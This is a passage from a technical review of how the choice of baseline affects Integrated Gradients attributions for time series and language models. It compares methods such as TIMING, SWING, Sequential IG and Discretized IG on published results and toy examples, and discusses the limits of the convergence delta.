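| Hospital, 50 readings | 0.342 | 0.366 | 7% | 0.172 | 0.177 | 3% |
| Hospital, 10% | 0.549 | 0.597 | 9% | 0.243 | 0.250 | 3% |
| Activity | 0.573 | 0.602 | 5% | 0.448 | 0.463 | 3% |
| Boiler | 0.752 | 1.578 | 110% | 0.759 | 1.259 | 66% |
| Seizures | 0.054 | 0.060 | 11% | 0.052 | 0.057 | 10% |
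| Wafers | 0.500 | 0.674 | 35% | 0.500 | 0.674 | 35% |
| Freezers | 0.405 | 0.409 | 1% | 0.405 | 0.409 | 1% |

In the first row, the standard errors for each method are 0.021 with zeros and 0.011 with averages, so the gain of 0.024 is about one standard error and the gain of 0.005 is less than half of one. Both methods may have explained the same networks, in which case the difference between them could vary less than these errors suggest, but it is small either way. Since each change counts twice, a gain of 0.024 means the predicted risk moved about 1.2 percentage points more, spread over 50 removals.

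The gain on the boiler data is much larger than its standard errors and stays large with averages. A network that detects a faulty valve by comparing sensors might behave this way, because shrinking all sensors together preserves much of the relationship between them. But the score can't confirm this explanation.

Jang and colleagues also masked single readings at random to test whether the segments matter. On the hospital data with zeros, random masking scored between 0.350 and 0.354, depending on the share of readings that moved, so it alone accounts for a third to a half of TIMING's gain. With averages, it scored 0.174 or 0.175, compared with 0.177 for segments. These differences are too small to show that whole segments are better than scattered readings on this dataset.

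The published segment settings scored highest with zeros among the twelve the paper compares on the same data, so the result makes the method look slightly better than it is. The lowest score, 0.345, came from ten segments of at most ten time steps. That setting fixes fewer than 4% of the readings, so it is nearly the same as plain IG.

### When the replacement is the method's own baseline

On all four datasets where zeros and averages give different scores, TIMING's relative gain is larger with zeros. Noise in the data could explain some of these differences, but there is also a reason to expect the pattern. TIMING measures what happens when some readings move towards zero while others keep their true values. A CPD test with zeros does almost the same thing, so it matches the method more closely than a test with averages.

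The advantage with zeros therefore comes partly from the design of the test. It shows that TIMING better predicts how the network reacts to zeros, which is useful if a zero represents a missing reading. The result is weaker evidence of what the network uses in real patients if a zero stands for an impossible blood pressure.

*Delta-XAI* (Kim, Mun and colleagues, 2025), a later paper from Jang's group, gives a reason to distrust zeros as replacements. It measured how far altered hospital records departed from a generative model's predictions. The error was 0.840 when removed readings were replaced with zeros, 0.222 with averages and 0.093 with the most recent earlier value. Using the most recent earlier value, on a task of explaining changes in a patient's predicted risk, TIMING scored 14.99 and IG 13.42 (both multiplied by 1,000), with standard errors below 0.1. TIMING's advantage therefore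 remains when the replacement differs from its baseline.

An independent test gives TIMING limited support. In *CoLaX*, Zhang, Frazzetto and colleagues (2026) used four artificial datasets in which the class depends on short patterns at known positions. Their main score, the area under the precision-recall curve, is 1 when a method ranks every time step in these patterns above all others.

| Dataset | IG | TIMING | CoLaX |
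|---|---|---|---|
| MCC-E | 0.363 | 0.364 | 0.933 |
| MCC-H | 0.436 | 0.446 | 0.977 |
| MTC-E | 0.147 | 0.188 | 0.723 |
| MTC-H | 0.310 | 0.402 | 0.920 |

TIMING beat IG on all four datasets, but only narrowly on the first two. On a separate measure of recall, it scored lower than IG on three of them, for example 0.206 against 0.496 on MTC-H. CoLaX, which scores whole segments, did far better than both. However, Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that data built around short patterns may favour such methods. Jang and colleagues object to tests of this kind more generally, because a network may not use the patterns that determined the labels.

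### Changing only the newest reading

Temporal Integrated Gradients goes further than TIMING and keeps every reading fixed except those at one time step. Enguehard (2023), in *Time Interpret*, a software library, describes it as follows. To score time step t, cut the series off after t, keep all earlier time steps at their true values, and move only the last one from its baseline value to its true value. For channel i, with baseline value x′ₜᵢ, the attribution is

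TIGₜᵢ = (xₜᵢ − x′ₜᵢ) × ∫₀¹ [∂F(x₁, …, xₜ₋₁, x′ₜ + α(xₜ − x′ₜ)) / ∂xₜᵢ] dα

Before rescaling, the attributions for time t sum to the prediction with the true last reading minus the prediction with that reading set to its baseline value. Each time step has its own comparison, so the scores for a whole series don't add up to a single difference in output. Enguehard also sums the scores over channels and rescales them.

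Earlier readings keep their actual values, so the series never shrinks as a whole, but the user still has to choose a baseline for the last reading. In the two-step model at (2, 3), a baseline of b for the second step gives that step an attribution of 2 × (3 − b). The attribution is 6 if b is zero, 2 if b repeats the previous reading, and 0 if b is a typical value of 3.

Cutting off the future also limits the method to measuring how much a reading affected the prediction at its own time step. In the river study by Kratzert and colleagues, winter snow affected the flow mainly when it melted in spring. Temporal Integrated Gradients would credit a snowy day in January for its effect on that day's predicted flow, which may be small, but not for its effect on the predicted flow in April. The method also requires a model that can make predictions from shortened series.

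### Using the previous window as the baseline

In continuous monitoring, people often want to know why a prediction has changed, so the previous reading is a natural baseline. Shifted Window Integrated Gradients (SWING), by Kim, Mun and colleagues, explains models that read a sliding window of recent data and update their prediction at every time step. It uses the window from one step earlier as the baseline, so the difference for each reading is its change since the previous reading. When the two windows are further apart, the path passes through all the real windows between them instead of following a straight line.

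SWING keeps completeness. For two times T₁ and T₂, it subtracts the attributions for the first prediction from those for the second, using the same baseline for both. The output at that baseline cancels:

[F(T₂) − F(x′)] − [F(T₁) − F(x′)] = F(T₂) − F(T₁)

It does this with the window before T₁ and again with the window before T₂, then averages the results.

This baseline is realistic, but it already contains nearly everything about the patient's condition. A fever that stays at 39.5 °C across all windows therefore gets no attribution. That is reasonable when explaining why the risk rose since the last hour, but not when explaining why the risk is high.

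SWING scored 23.87 on the task where IG scored 13.42 and TIMING 14.99. However, the test replaced each removed reading with the last earlier one, which is also SWING's baseline value, so the test and the method represented missing data in the same way. The same was true when TIMING was tested with zeros.

The advantage was also less clear when the two predictions were 24 steps apart. A version without SWING's previous-window baseline or its path through real windows had a better CPD than SWING, 45.82 compared with 41.07. SWING did better when the test removed the lowest-ranked readings first, which should change the prediction little. The total change was 60.29 with SWING and 104.05 with the other version.

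An outside test did not confirm that SWING is better. *AdaptiveDeltaXAI* (Rajkumar, Amure and colleagues, 2026) compared five attribution methods, including SWING, on 50 predictions from temperature readings in simulated data-centre sensor data. The test altered inputs and measured the effect on the change in prediction. The researchers wrote their own version of SWING and had not shown that it gives the same numbers as the original, so a difference in the code could have contributed to the result.

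### Attributing to frequencies and other components

A single reading often means little by itself, even with a good baseline. Kechris, Dan and Atienza (2026), in *Time series saliency maps*, therefore apply IG to components of the signal, such as its frequencies or its trend and seasonal cycle. Their method, cross-domain IG, uses a reversible transform T that turns the series x into components z. The network still receives a time series, which the inverse transform rebuilds from the components. For components that are real numbers, the attribution is

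IGᵢ = (zᵢ − z′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ [∂F(T⁻¹(z′ + α(z − z′))) / ∂zᵢ] dα

Frequencies need complex numbers, for which the paper derives a similar formula. Completeness holds in both cases.

For the two-step model, suppose the components are the average of the two steps, m, and half their difference, h = (x₂ − x₁)/2. The output x₁x₂ is then m² − h². At the input (2, 3), m is 2.5 and h is 0.5. With a baseline of (0, 0), the attributions are 6.25 for m and −0.25 for h. With a baseline of (2, 0), where m is 1 and h is −1, they are 5.25 for m and 0.75 for h. Changing the baseline therefore changes the attribution for h from negative to positive.

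The method doesn't resolve either of Jang and colleagues' complaints when the transform is linear, as the Fourier transform is. A straight line between two sets of frequencies is also a straight line between the two corresponding series, so the network receives the same inputs as in ordinary IG, and only the division of credit changes. With a zero baseline, those inputs are still scaled-down copies of the original series.

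Attributing the output to frequencies can be more useful than attributing it to time points. Kechris and colleagues explained a network that estimates heart rate from an optical sensor on the wrist. Deleting the highest-ranked 3% of frequencies changed the estimate by 66.39 beats per minute on average. Deleting the highest-ranked 3% of time points changed it by 10.13, hardly more than the 8.53 for a random deletion. The comparison favours frequencies, because a regular pulse is concentrated in a few of them and deleting one alters the whole recording. Even so, ranking time points was of little use for finding what this network relied on.

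Kechris and colleagues acknowledge that they used a single zero baseline and that another could change the attributions. The meaning of zero also depends on the transform. Setting every frequency component to zero gives a silent signal, but setting every value to zero in the cepstrum, another transform they use, gives a single sharp spike. A silent signal has no cepstrum, because the cepstrum takes the logarithm of the frequency components and the logarithm of zero is undefined.

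On the activity data, the frequency version did better than TIMING when the replacement values were zeros (a CPD of 0.624 against 0.602), but worse when they were averages (0.207 against 0.463).

*GRAIL* (Menadjiev, Shen and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar problem with methods that score whole regions of a series. These methods replace a region with a flat line, noise or an artificial signal with similar frequencies, and the explanation often depends mainly on which replacement is used. GRAIL scores medically meaningful regions, such as the P wave and QRS complex of a heartbeat, and uses a generative model to fill in realistic replacements. The user must then choose whose recordings to train that model on, which is much like choosing the baselines for expected gradients.

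## How does the baseline change which words appear to matter?

A missing word is harder to define than a missing sensor reading, which people can often represent with a value such as zero current or a patient's usual heart rate. A language model reads each token as an embedding, and no embedding clearly means that a word is absent. Researchers have used a vector of zeros, the padding token, the mask token and the average of all embeddings as the baseline, and this choice can change which words seem to matter most.

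A toy model shows how the baseline can change which word in "not good" appears to matter. The model rates a film by multiplying the first word's value, n, by the second word's value, g. "Good" has the value 2 and "bad" has −2. "Quite" has the value 1, which leaves the rating unchanged, and "not" has −1, which reverses its sign. The output for "not good" is therefore −1 × 2 = −2, a negative rating.

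| Baseline | Values | Output there | Attribution of "not" | Attribution of "good" | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All zeros | (0, 0) | 0 | −1 | −1 | −2 |
| "Quite" and a neutral word | (1, 0) | 0 | −2 | 0 | −2 |
| "Quite good" | (1, 2) | 2 | −4 | 0 | −4 |
| "Not bad" | (−1, −2) | 2 | 0 | −4 | −4 |

With the zero baseline, "not" and "good" share the negative score equally. With the neutral phrase as the baseline, "not" gets the whole score, because "good" makes the prediction more positive on the first half of the path and more negative on the second, and the two effects cancel. The last two baselines are real phrases with positive predictions. Each differs from the input by one word, and that word gets the whole score.

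Such uneven splits occur in practice. In *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers*, Aghababaei, Nikadon and colleagues (2025) applied IG to a network that rates how strongly a text expresses agency, the capacity to set and pursue goals. In the phrase "not lazy", "not" got most of the score. To make the results easier to read, they added up the scores of grammatically linked words, so "not lazy" appeared as one unit. They also set a word's score to zero if its sign disagreed with the overall rating, so readers of the final display can't see which words counted against that rating.

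### Points between words

IG computes gradients at points between the baseline and the sentence, and these points usually match no word. *Discretized Integrated Gradients for Explaining Language Models* measured the distance from such points to the nearest real word. On sentences from film reviews, this distance averaged 0.344 for the language model DistilBERT and 0.669 for RoBERTa. The paper argues that gradients at these points may be unreliable because the model learned to process real words.

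Integrated Gradients also moves all the words from the baseline toward the input at the same time. Enguehard (2023), in *Sequential Integrated Gradients*, points out that the intermediate sentences may mean something quite different from the original, or nothing at all.

There is little direct evidence that distance from real words makes attributions worse, though both concerns are reasonable. The Discretized IG paper compared this distance with a removal score for nine combinations of model and dataset. The correlations ranged from −0.68 to 1.00 and averaged 0.32. Each one used only three methods, so it could easily be high or low by chance.

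### Four stand-ins for a missing word

For text, Sundararajan and colleagues justified using the zero vector as the baseline by arguing that training tends to give unimportant words short embedding vectors. If less important words have shorter vectors, a word of no importance should have a vector of length zero. The argument makes sense for a network that uses the length of an embedding directly.

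The argument is weaker for most current language models, which rescale vectors to a standard size before each layer processes them. The embeddings (3, 4) and (0.3, 0.4), for example, point in the same direction, so they are almost identical after rescaling. An unscaled copy of each vector bypasses this step, so size still has some influence, but a word with a short vector isn't necessarily unimportant. Rescaling also makes gradients larger near zero. Adding 0.1 to one coordinate turns (0.3, 0.4) about ten times as far as (3, 4).

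*Entropy-Guided Token Dropout* (2025) hid some tokens while continuing to train a language model. Gradients often became infinite when a zero vector replaced the hidden tokens. Using the average embedding instead stopped this. The study did not test attributions, but it shows that a zero vector can be a difficult input for a language model, which is another reason for caution about using one as a baseline.

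Models normally ignore the padding token, but they have to process it when it serves as a baseline. Enguehard objects that training leaves the padding vector unchanged, so it could by chance be close to a real word's vector. IG would then give that word almost no attribution. *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients* (Sinha Roy and Kundu, 2024) suggests the opposite problem, that training may have changed the padding vector. Neither paper measures how close the padding vector is to the vectors of real words.

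Some models, such as BERT and RoBERTa, have a mask token because they learn by predicting hidden words. Enguehard argues that the mask token's vector should ideally be as close to one word as to any other, since it replaces all kinds of words during training. But a mask represents an unknown word, which is not quite the same as no word. BERT's training also hides only about 15% of the tokens, so a sentence made entirely of masks is unlike its training examples. If BERT is later trained on reviews to classify sentiment, that training may not include any masks.

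The average embedding represents a typical word, much as the mean baseline represents a typical sensor reading. But Aghababaei and colleagues average over the vocabulary list, where a rare word fragment counts as much as "the", so their average may differ considerably from the average over words in actual text.

Researchers often leave some tokens unchanged in the baseline, whichever vector they choose for the rest. Aghababaei and colleagues keep the markers at the start and end of a text. *Real Images, Worse Judgments* replaces only the user's words and keeps the template around them, so the baseline still has the format that the model expects. The unchanged tokens always get an attribution of zero, so this kind of baseline can't show whether the template affected the answer.

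### What a model outputs for an empty sentence

Sinha Roy and Kundu compared masks and padding by giving a model inputs of only masks or only padding. They followed the original advice that the model's output at the baseline should be near zero.

| Model output for | 1 token | 10 tokens | 25 tokens | 50 tokens | 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only masks | 1.36 | 0.48 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
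| Only padding | 1.40 | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 1.12 |

If a 100-token review had an output of 3, its attributions would sum to 2.93 with the mask baseline and 1.88 with the padding baseline. For texts of 25 tokens or more, the mask baseline gives attributions that sum to much closer to the full output. For a single token, the model's outputs for the two baselines are about equally far from zero.

These outputs can't be probabilities, since some are above 1. If they are raw scores for one of two classes, a score near zero indicates an undecided model only if the other class also scores near zero, and the paper doesn't report that other score. As with the two time steps, a low output also doesn't determine how IG divides the total.

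The result also doesn't carry over to every model. Aghababaei and colleagues ran a similar test on their RoBERTa-based agency network. The output for masks was fairly constant across text lengths but always further from zero than the output for zero vectors. The outputs for padding and the average embedding came closest to zero for texts of about 10 to 20 tokens, but were further from zero than the output for zero vectors at all other lengths. The same advice could therefore lead people to choose masks for one network and zero vectors for another.

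### Separating the baseline from the path

Three methods change the path that IG takes through a text. Discretized IG replaces the straight line with a path that stays near real words. It starts at the word and searches its closest neighbours in the vocabulary, 500 in the main setting. It picks one, adjusts any coordinate that doesn't lie between the word and the baseline, and repeats the process from the chosen neighbour, about 30 times in all. Because of the adjustments, the points don't match real words exactly, but they are closer to them than IG's points are. For DistilBERT, the average distance fell from 0.344 to about 0.23.

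Sinha Roy and Kundu's Uniform Discretized IG first places evenly spaced points on the straight line and then moves each towards a nearby word. This keeps the path close to the line.

Sequential IG, Enguehard's method, moves one word at a time and keeps the rest of the sentence intact. For word i, the baseline x̄ⁱ is the original sentence with only that word replaced by a mask. The attribution of dimension j of its embedding is

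SIGᵢⱼ = (xᵢⱼ − x̄ⁱᵢⱼ) × ∫₀¹ [∂F(x̄ⁱ + α(x − x̄ⁱ)) / ∂xᵢⱼ] dα

The method sums these values over the dimensions and rescales the word scores. It resembles Temporal Integrated Gradients but also keeps the words that come later in the text.

Enguehard ran IG, Discretized IG and Sequential IG with both padding and masks as the baseline, so the effect of the baseline can be separated from that of the method. The models were BERT, DistilBERT and RoBERTa, each trained to judge sentiment on three collections of film reviews. Comprehensiveness, one of the scores, measures how far the probability of the predicted class falls after deleting the 20% of words ranked most important, so higher is better. The table gives the average over the nine combinations of model and collection.

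| Method | Path | Padding baseline | Mask baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| IG | Straight line, all words together | 0.19 | 0.39 |
| Discretized IG | Near real words, all words together | 0.24 | 0.27 |
| Sequential IG | Straight line, one word at a time | 0.39 | 0.41 |

Changing only the baseline from padding to masks doubled the score of plain IG. Discretized IG beat IG in all nine combinations with padding, which agrees with the results in the paper that introduced it, but lost in all nine with masks. Keeping the path near real words therefore helped only with a baseline that suited IG badly. Discretized IG may gain less from the mask because its steps from neighbour to neighbour can stay far from the baseline for most of the path.

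Enguehard also reports log-odds, the change in the logarithm of the predicted probability. This score is less useful for comparing baselines because Enguehard seems to have replaced the removed words with whichever token served as the baseline. Multiplying the gradient by the input needs no baseline, so its scores should be the same in the padding and mask results. For BERT on one dataset, its comprehensiveness was 0.092 in both, but its log-odds changed from −0.454 with padding to −0.263 with masks.

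The original Discretized IG study also suggests that the details of the path matter less than they seem to. In one version, each step went to a random word from the whole vocabulary instead of a close neighbour. On long film reviews with DistilBERT, log-odds was −0.446 for IG, −0.834 for random words and −0.878 for the best version, where lower is better. Random words thus gave about 90% of the best version's improvement over IG. In a separate test, people preferred Discretized IG's explanations to IG's, but they were judging how well the highlighted words justified the prediction, not whether the model used those words.

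The comparison between Uniform Discretized IG and IG also mixes the effect of the path with that of the baseline. Sinha Roy and Kundu used masks as the baseline for their own method, but their six scores for IG on one collection are identical to those published earlier with padding. On that collection, the new method had a comprehensiveness of 0.389 with DistilBERT, compared with 0.248 for IG. Enguehard had already reported 0.445 for IG with masks, and Enguehard's scores are higher than the new method's in all six combinations of model and collection that both papers cover. The samples and code may differ, but these results give little reason to credit the new path for the improvement.

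### Why replacing one word at a time is less sensitive

Sequential IG scored almost the same with padding as with masks, and the toy model helps to explain this. With zeros as the baseline, the method keeps "good" in place and moves "not" from 0 to −1, which gives "not" a score of −2. It then keeps "not" in place and moves "good" from 0 to 2, which gives "good" −2 as well. If the baseline for "not" changes to the value of "quite", the score of "not" becomes −4, but "good" still gets −2, because changing one word's baseline affects only that word's score. In ordinary IG, the same change moved the score of "good" from −1 to 0.

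There is also a simpler way to compute these word scores. Completeness holds separately for each word, so before rescaling, its values sum to

Σⱼ SIGᵢⱼ = F(x) − F(x̄ⁱ)

The right-hand side is the output for the original sentence minus the output with that one word masked. Neither term depends on the path, so points along it that match no word can't distort the exact score. For a 25-word sentence, the average length in one of the collections, 26 runs of the model would give the exact scores, whereas Sequential IG with 50 steps needs 1,250 gradients. Rescaling divides all the scores by the same number and leaves the ranking unchanged. Apart from numerical error, Sequential IG therefore ranks words exactly as masking them one at a time would.

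Enguehard gives several sentences in which changing the path changed the top words. In "this is junk food cinema at its greasiest", the model splits the last word into "gr", "ea" and "siest". The top 20% of tokens were "junk" and "gr" with IG, and "junk" and "ea" with Sequential IG. Neither fragment means much to a reader, and adding the scores of all three fragments, as Aghababaei and colleagues do for split words, might remove the disagreement.

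### A study that found the mask baseline worst

Enguehard recommends masks wherever a model has them, and Sinha Roy and Kundu agree. Aghababaei and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion after testing zeros, masks, padding and the average embedding on about 4,700 texts, including tweets, sentences from film reviews and stories about verbal abuse. Comprehensiveness differed little between the four, but masks were consistently the worst, and the difference was statistically significant. Masks also did worst on sufficiency, which measures how well the top words alone preserve the output, at least when only a small share of words remained. The other three baselines did about equally well, and the researchers chose zeros partly because the output at that baseline was low.

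The type of language model can't explain the disagreement by itself. Enguehard also tested RoBERTa, and on one collection comprehensiveness rose from 0.227 with padding to 0.405 with masks. But the agency network gives a rating instead of choosing a class. Aghababaei and colleagues also ranked words by absolute attribution, so their test removed words that strongly opposed the rating as well as words that supported it. Their baselines also kept the markers at the start and end of each text. No experiment has changed these differences one at a time, so it is unclear which of them matters.

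They also found that Sequential IG rarely improved on IG, even though it took about ten times as long. It had better comprehensiveness only for texts of up to about ten tokens. One possible reason is that longer texts often express the same thing twice. If a reviewer calls a film both "brilliant" and "wonderful", masking either word alone may change little. But Enguehard found clear gains on full-length reviews, so length can't be the whole explanation. There is good evidence for the recommendation to use masks with sentiment classifiers, but not with every model that has a mask token.

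### Models that generate text

Chatbots and similar systems mostly use autoregressive models, which predict each token from the ones before it. These models usually have no mask token, since their training doesn't hide words. Enguehard suggests padding as the baseline for them, and Sinha Roy and Kundu suggest either padding or zeros.

Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, object that both choices are out-of-distribution for autoregressive models. These models are not trained to treat a zero vector or a padding token as missing information. The output at such a baseline may therefore reflect the model's reaction to an unfamiliar input, which is then included in the attributions.

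The path from the baseline to the text can distort IG's attributions. *Jacobian Scopes* (Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues, 2026) studied a text for which Llama 3.2 considered the word "liberal" as a description of a person. The gradient at the full text ranked "Columbia" as the most influential token. IG with a zero baseline gave much more weight to the first tokens, and "Columbia" no longer stood out.

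Liu and colleagues then looked at the gradients at individual points on the path. At about 1% of full strength, the gradients were large and lay almost entirely on the first few tokens, falling off roughly exponentially after that. They attribute this to the attention sink, the tendency of language models to give much of their attention to the first tokens, whatever those tokens are. Further along the path, function words such as "and" often had the largest gradients. The gradients resembled those of the original sentence only near the full text.

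The rescaling of vectors described above probably contributes to the large gradients near zero. Liu and colleagues also score each token by the length of its attribution vector instead of the usual sum over dimensions, which may exaggerate the effect. If a token has attributions of 5 and −5 on two dimensions, the usual score is 0, but the length is about 7.1. Early tokens with large attributions that mostly cancel would therefore look important in their results but unimportant in an ordinary IG map.

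The problem also seems to affect some models more than others. Liu and colleagues replaced the top-ranked tokens with padding and measured the drop in the log-probability of the correct next word. The table compares IG with gradient times input, which uses the gradient only at the full text, not at other points on the path. A more negative score is better.

| Model | Random tokens | IG, zero baseline | Gradient times input |
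|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 3B | −0.34 | −0.77 | −1.32 |
| Qwen2.5, 3B | −0.54 | −1.80 | −1.81 |
| Gemma 3, 4B | −0.25 | −0.51 | −0.51 |

Including the rest of the path made the ranking much worse for Llama. It made almost no difference for Qwen and Gemma, although it took about twenty times as much computation. These results show that IG can fail badly on one large language model, but they don't support Liu and colleagues' general conclusion that it performs poorly on such models. *GrAInS* (2025), which used attributions to steer language models, found IG the most reliable of the gradient methods it tried. None of these comparisons shows whether a different baseline would have helped Llama.

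### Training a model to understand missing words

Madsen and colleagues address the problem by changing the model. Their Steerling-8B is a diffusion language model trained on texts with anywhere from almost none to almost all of the tokens masked. They use the mask embedding as the baseline for IG and describe it as a learned representation of "no information at this position".

This is a stronger case for masks than in BERT, where most of the text always remains visible during training. It also fits the approach of Aswal and Hudelot, who created their baseline by masking the prompt of a diffusion language model. However, Madsen and colleagues overstate the case when they describe the whole path as states on which the model trained. In training, each token is either fully masked or fully present, so training covers only the two ends of the path. Steerling-8B was not trained on a point halfway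 between the mask embedding and "good", just as other models are not trained on the points between words.

They don't compare masks with other baselines on this model, so the size of the benefit is unknown. The solution also requires training a model in a particular way from the start, so it doesn't help people who want to explain an existing autoregressive model.

*DeltaTrace* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains why a reasoning model gave a particular response, using only the baseline and the original input and none of the points in between. It is not a form of IG. It computes the log-probability of the complete response twice, once with the original prompt and once with selected prompt tokens replaced by the end-of-text token. It then works backwards through the network to divide the difference among the selected tokens. For every operation, it uses the actual change between the two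 runs instead of a gradient. When two quantities are multiplied, it splits their joint effect equally, which gives the same result as IG for a single product. The token scores sum to the difference in log-probability.

On a task where the model had to find two values hidden in a long text, the 10% of tokens that DeltaTrace ranked highest contained 78% of the relevant ones, compared with 53% for FlashTrace, an earlier method. *DeltaTrace* tries only the end-of-text token as a replacement, so it can't show that this token is a good choice. Liu and colleagues avoided that token where they could because it can act as an attention sink, but they couldn't avoid it in Qwen, where it also serves as padding. The removal tests in *DeltaTrace* also replace words with the end-of-text token, so they may favour the method, as some tests of TIMING and SWING did.

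### A contrasting prompt as the baseline

Another option is to use a different real prompt as the baseline instead of trying to represent an absent word. To explain why a model completes "The capital of France is" with "Paris", the baseline could be "The capital of Spain is", and the output to explain would be the score for "Paris" minus the score for "Madrid". Only one token changes along the path, and the model can process the prompts at both ends normally.

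A contrasting prompt explains only why the model gave one answer rather than another, and the user has to choose the other answer. Suppose the prompt is "The capital of France is" and the baseline changes only the country. "France" gets all the attribution, and "capital" gets zero because it appears in both prompts, even though changing it to "currency" would also stop the model from answering "Paris". With "The currency of France is" as the baseline, "capital" would get all the attribution and "France" would get none. The two prompts also have to line up token by token, which limits the available contrasts.

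This kind of baseline is more informative for the inner parts of a model. In 2024, Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov introduced edge attribution patching with Integrated Gradients, which estimates how much each connection between a model's components contributes to an answer. For each connection, the method takes the difference between the sending component's outputs for the two prompts. It multiplies this difference by the gradient at the receiving component, averaged over points between the two prompts' embeddings. Although only "France" differs in the input, the model's activations at later words can also differ, so connections at those words can still get credit. The researchers found that this method described a model's inner workings more faithfully than the same method with a gradient at a single point.

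*LIG* (2026) applies IG within single layers, where each token's new vector depends on the vectors of all the tokens. One of its baselines replaces every input vector with the vector of the token whose output is being explained. This shows what the other tokens add, but the token's own vector doesn't change, so its contribution is always zero, even if the token affects its own output.

The paper estimates this missing score using the zero baseline. Suppose that with zeros, the token itself contributes 6 and the other tokens contribute 4 in total. If the other tokens contribute 2 in total with the second baseline, the paper multiplies 6 by 2/4 and reports 3 for the token itself. The final scores therefore combine results from both baselines, and they assume that the token and the other tokens share credit in the same proportion under each.

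One can average the attributions over many contrasting prompts, as expected gradients does over its baselines. *XU-RS* (2026) does this for a measure of a language model's uncertainty, using 256 training prompts as baselines for one model and three sets of 1,024 for another.

The replacement can also be a learned vector. Li and Janson's optimal ablation, also from 2024, replaces one component's output with the same constant vector in every text. The vector is chosen to minimise the model's average loss, a measure of its prediction errors. Zero and the component's average output are constants too, so neither can give a lower average loss on the same data. A vector for missing words could be learned in the same way after training, without a mask token. It would depend on the texts and the loss used to find it, so a vector chosen for next-word prediction might not leave a sentiment classifier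 undecided.

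## Do completeness and a small convergence delta show that an attribution can be trusted?

Completeness holds for every baseline, so it cannot show that a baseline is a good one. Software approximates the attributions, and the convergence delta measures how far their sum is from the total that completeness requires. A small delta suggests that the calculation worked, but it is weak evidence that the attributions show what the model relies on.

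### How software computes the delta

The delta is the sum of the computed attributions minus the difference in output:

δ = Σᵢ IGᵢ − [F(x) − F(x′)]

The second part requires only one run of the model on the input and one on the baseline. Captum returns a delta for each example if the user asks for it, and its documentation describes the delta as a possible proxy for the correctness of the approximation. By default, Captum uses 50 points along the path and Gauss–Legendre quadrature, which places and weights the points to integrate smooth functions accurately.

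Sundararajan and colleagues used a simpler right-endpoint sum, which averages the gradients at the ends of m equal steps along the path. They found that 20 to 300 steps usually brought the sum within 5% of the required total, and they advised users to check the total and add steps if it was too far off. Their translation model needed 100 to 1,000 steps because it was highly nonlinear.

The delta is good at detecting sharp changes that fall between the points. Suppose a model has one feature, and its output jumps from 0 to 1 between 50.1% and 50.9% of the way along the path. With either 50 or 100 equal steps, no point falls within the jump, so the attribution is 0. Comparing only these two results would suggest that the calculation had converged, but the delta is −1 in both cases. With 200 steps, one point falls within the jump and the attribution is 0.625.

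Once the steps are small enough, doubling their number should roughly halve the error of a right-endpoint sum. *Causal Integrated Gradients* (2026) reports this pattern for a variant of IG. If the delta stops shrinking, the cause is probably something other than the number of steps. The code might compute gradients for one class and compare their sum with the output for another, or it might leave dropout on, so that parts of the network are randomly switched off as they are during training.

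### How large is too large?

*Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* suggests comparing the delta with the size of the output. It is safer to compare it with the difference between the outputs at the input and the baseline, because that difference is what the attributions are meant to explain. If the output is 100 at the input and 99 at the baseline, a delta of 0.5 is only 0.5% of the output but half of the difference.

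Measuring the delta as a share of the output difference fails when that difference is near zero. In the model that multiplies two time steps, the input (2, 3) and the baseline (1, 6) both have an output of 6. The exact attributions are 4.5 and −4.5. A right-endpoint sum with 50 steps gives 4.47 and −4.53, so the delta is −0.06. This error is less than 1% of the attributions' total absolute value, but its share of the output difference is undefined because that difference is zero.

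One solution is to combine an absolute and a relative tolerance, such as accepting a delta of up to 0.01 plus 5% of the output difference. The absolute part has to suit the output's units, since an error of 0.01 is large for a probability near zero but tiny for a temperature.

### Why the delta cannot rank baselines

The same model shows why a smaller delta doesn't mean a better baseline. With a baseline of (a, b), the gradient for x₁ rises evenly from b to 3. The right-endpoint sum overestimates its average by (3 − b)/(2m), because the average of k/m for k = 1 to m is ½ + 1/(2m) instead of ½. Multiplying by the distance 2 − a gives the error in the first attribution. The error in the second is the same size, so

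δ = (2 − a)(3 − b)/m

With 50 steps, the three baselines give these results:

| Baseline | Exact attributions | Computed attributions | Delta |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 3 and 3 | 3.06 and 3.06 | 0.12 |
| (1, 0) | 1.5 and 4.5 | 1.53 and 4.53 | 0.06 |
| (2, 0) | 0 and 6 | 0 and 6 | 0 |

With the baseline (2, 0), the convergence delta is zero, but so is the first time step's attribution. The first time step has the same value in the baseline and the input, so the gradient for the second time step is constant along the path, and any number of integration steps averages it exactly.

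The formula also shows that the delta shrinks as the baseline approaches the input. If the baseline is (1.9, 2.9), the delta is 0.0002, or 0.04% of the output difference. If the baseline equals the input, the delta and all the attributions are zero. Choosing the baseline with the smallest delta would therefore favour baselines close to the input, which leave little output difference to attribute.

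The delta also depends on the integration rule. Captum's default, Gauss–Legendre quadrature, is exact when the gradient changes at a constant rate along the path, so it would give all three baselines a delta of zero, apart from rounding. The deltas in the table differ because they were computed with the right-endpoint rule. Changing the rule would not remove the differences in credit, which come from the baselines.

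Comparing deltas between methods has similar problems. *Causal Integrated Gradients* reports a median absolute delta of 0.0675 for its own method and 0.0033 for IG on a dataset with 6,941 features. The paper argues that the 20-fold difference doesn't indicate worse attributions, because its method estimates an additional derivative numerically. This is reasonable, but a larger numerical error is still a reason to use more steps.

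### Errors can cancel in the sum

The delta is the sum of the errors in all the features' attributions, so positive and negative errors can cancel. In a small example from Captum's documentation, the model is ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂)), the input is (5, 2) and the baseline is zero. The exact attributions are 3.3333 and −1.3333, and the computed ones are 3.3428 and −1.3371. The errors of 0.0095 and −0.0038 partly cancel, so the delta of 0.0057 is smaller than the error in the first attribution.

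The errors can also cancel completely. Suppose a function g jumps from 0 to 1 about halfway along the path, and the model computes g(x₁) − g(x₂). With the baseline (0, 0) and the input (1, 1), the exact attributions are 1 and −1. A right-endpoint sum with 50 steps misses both jumps and gives 0 and 0. These sum to 0, which equals the output difference, so the delta is exactly zero even though both attributions are wrong.

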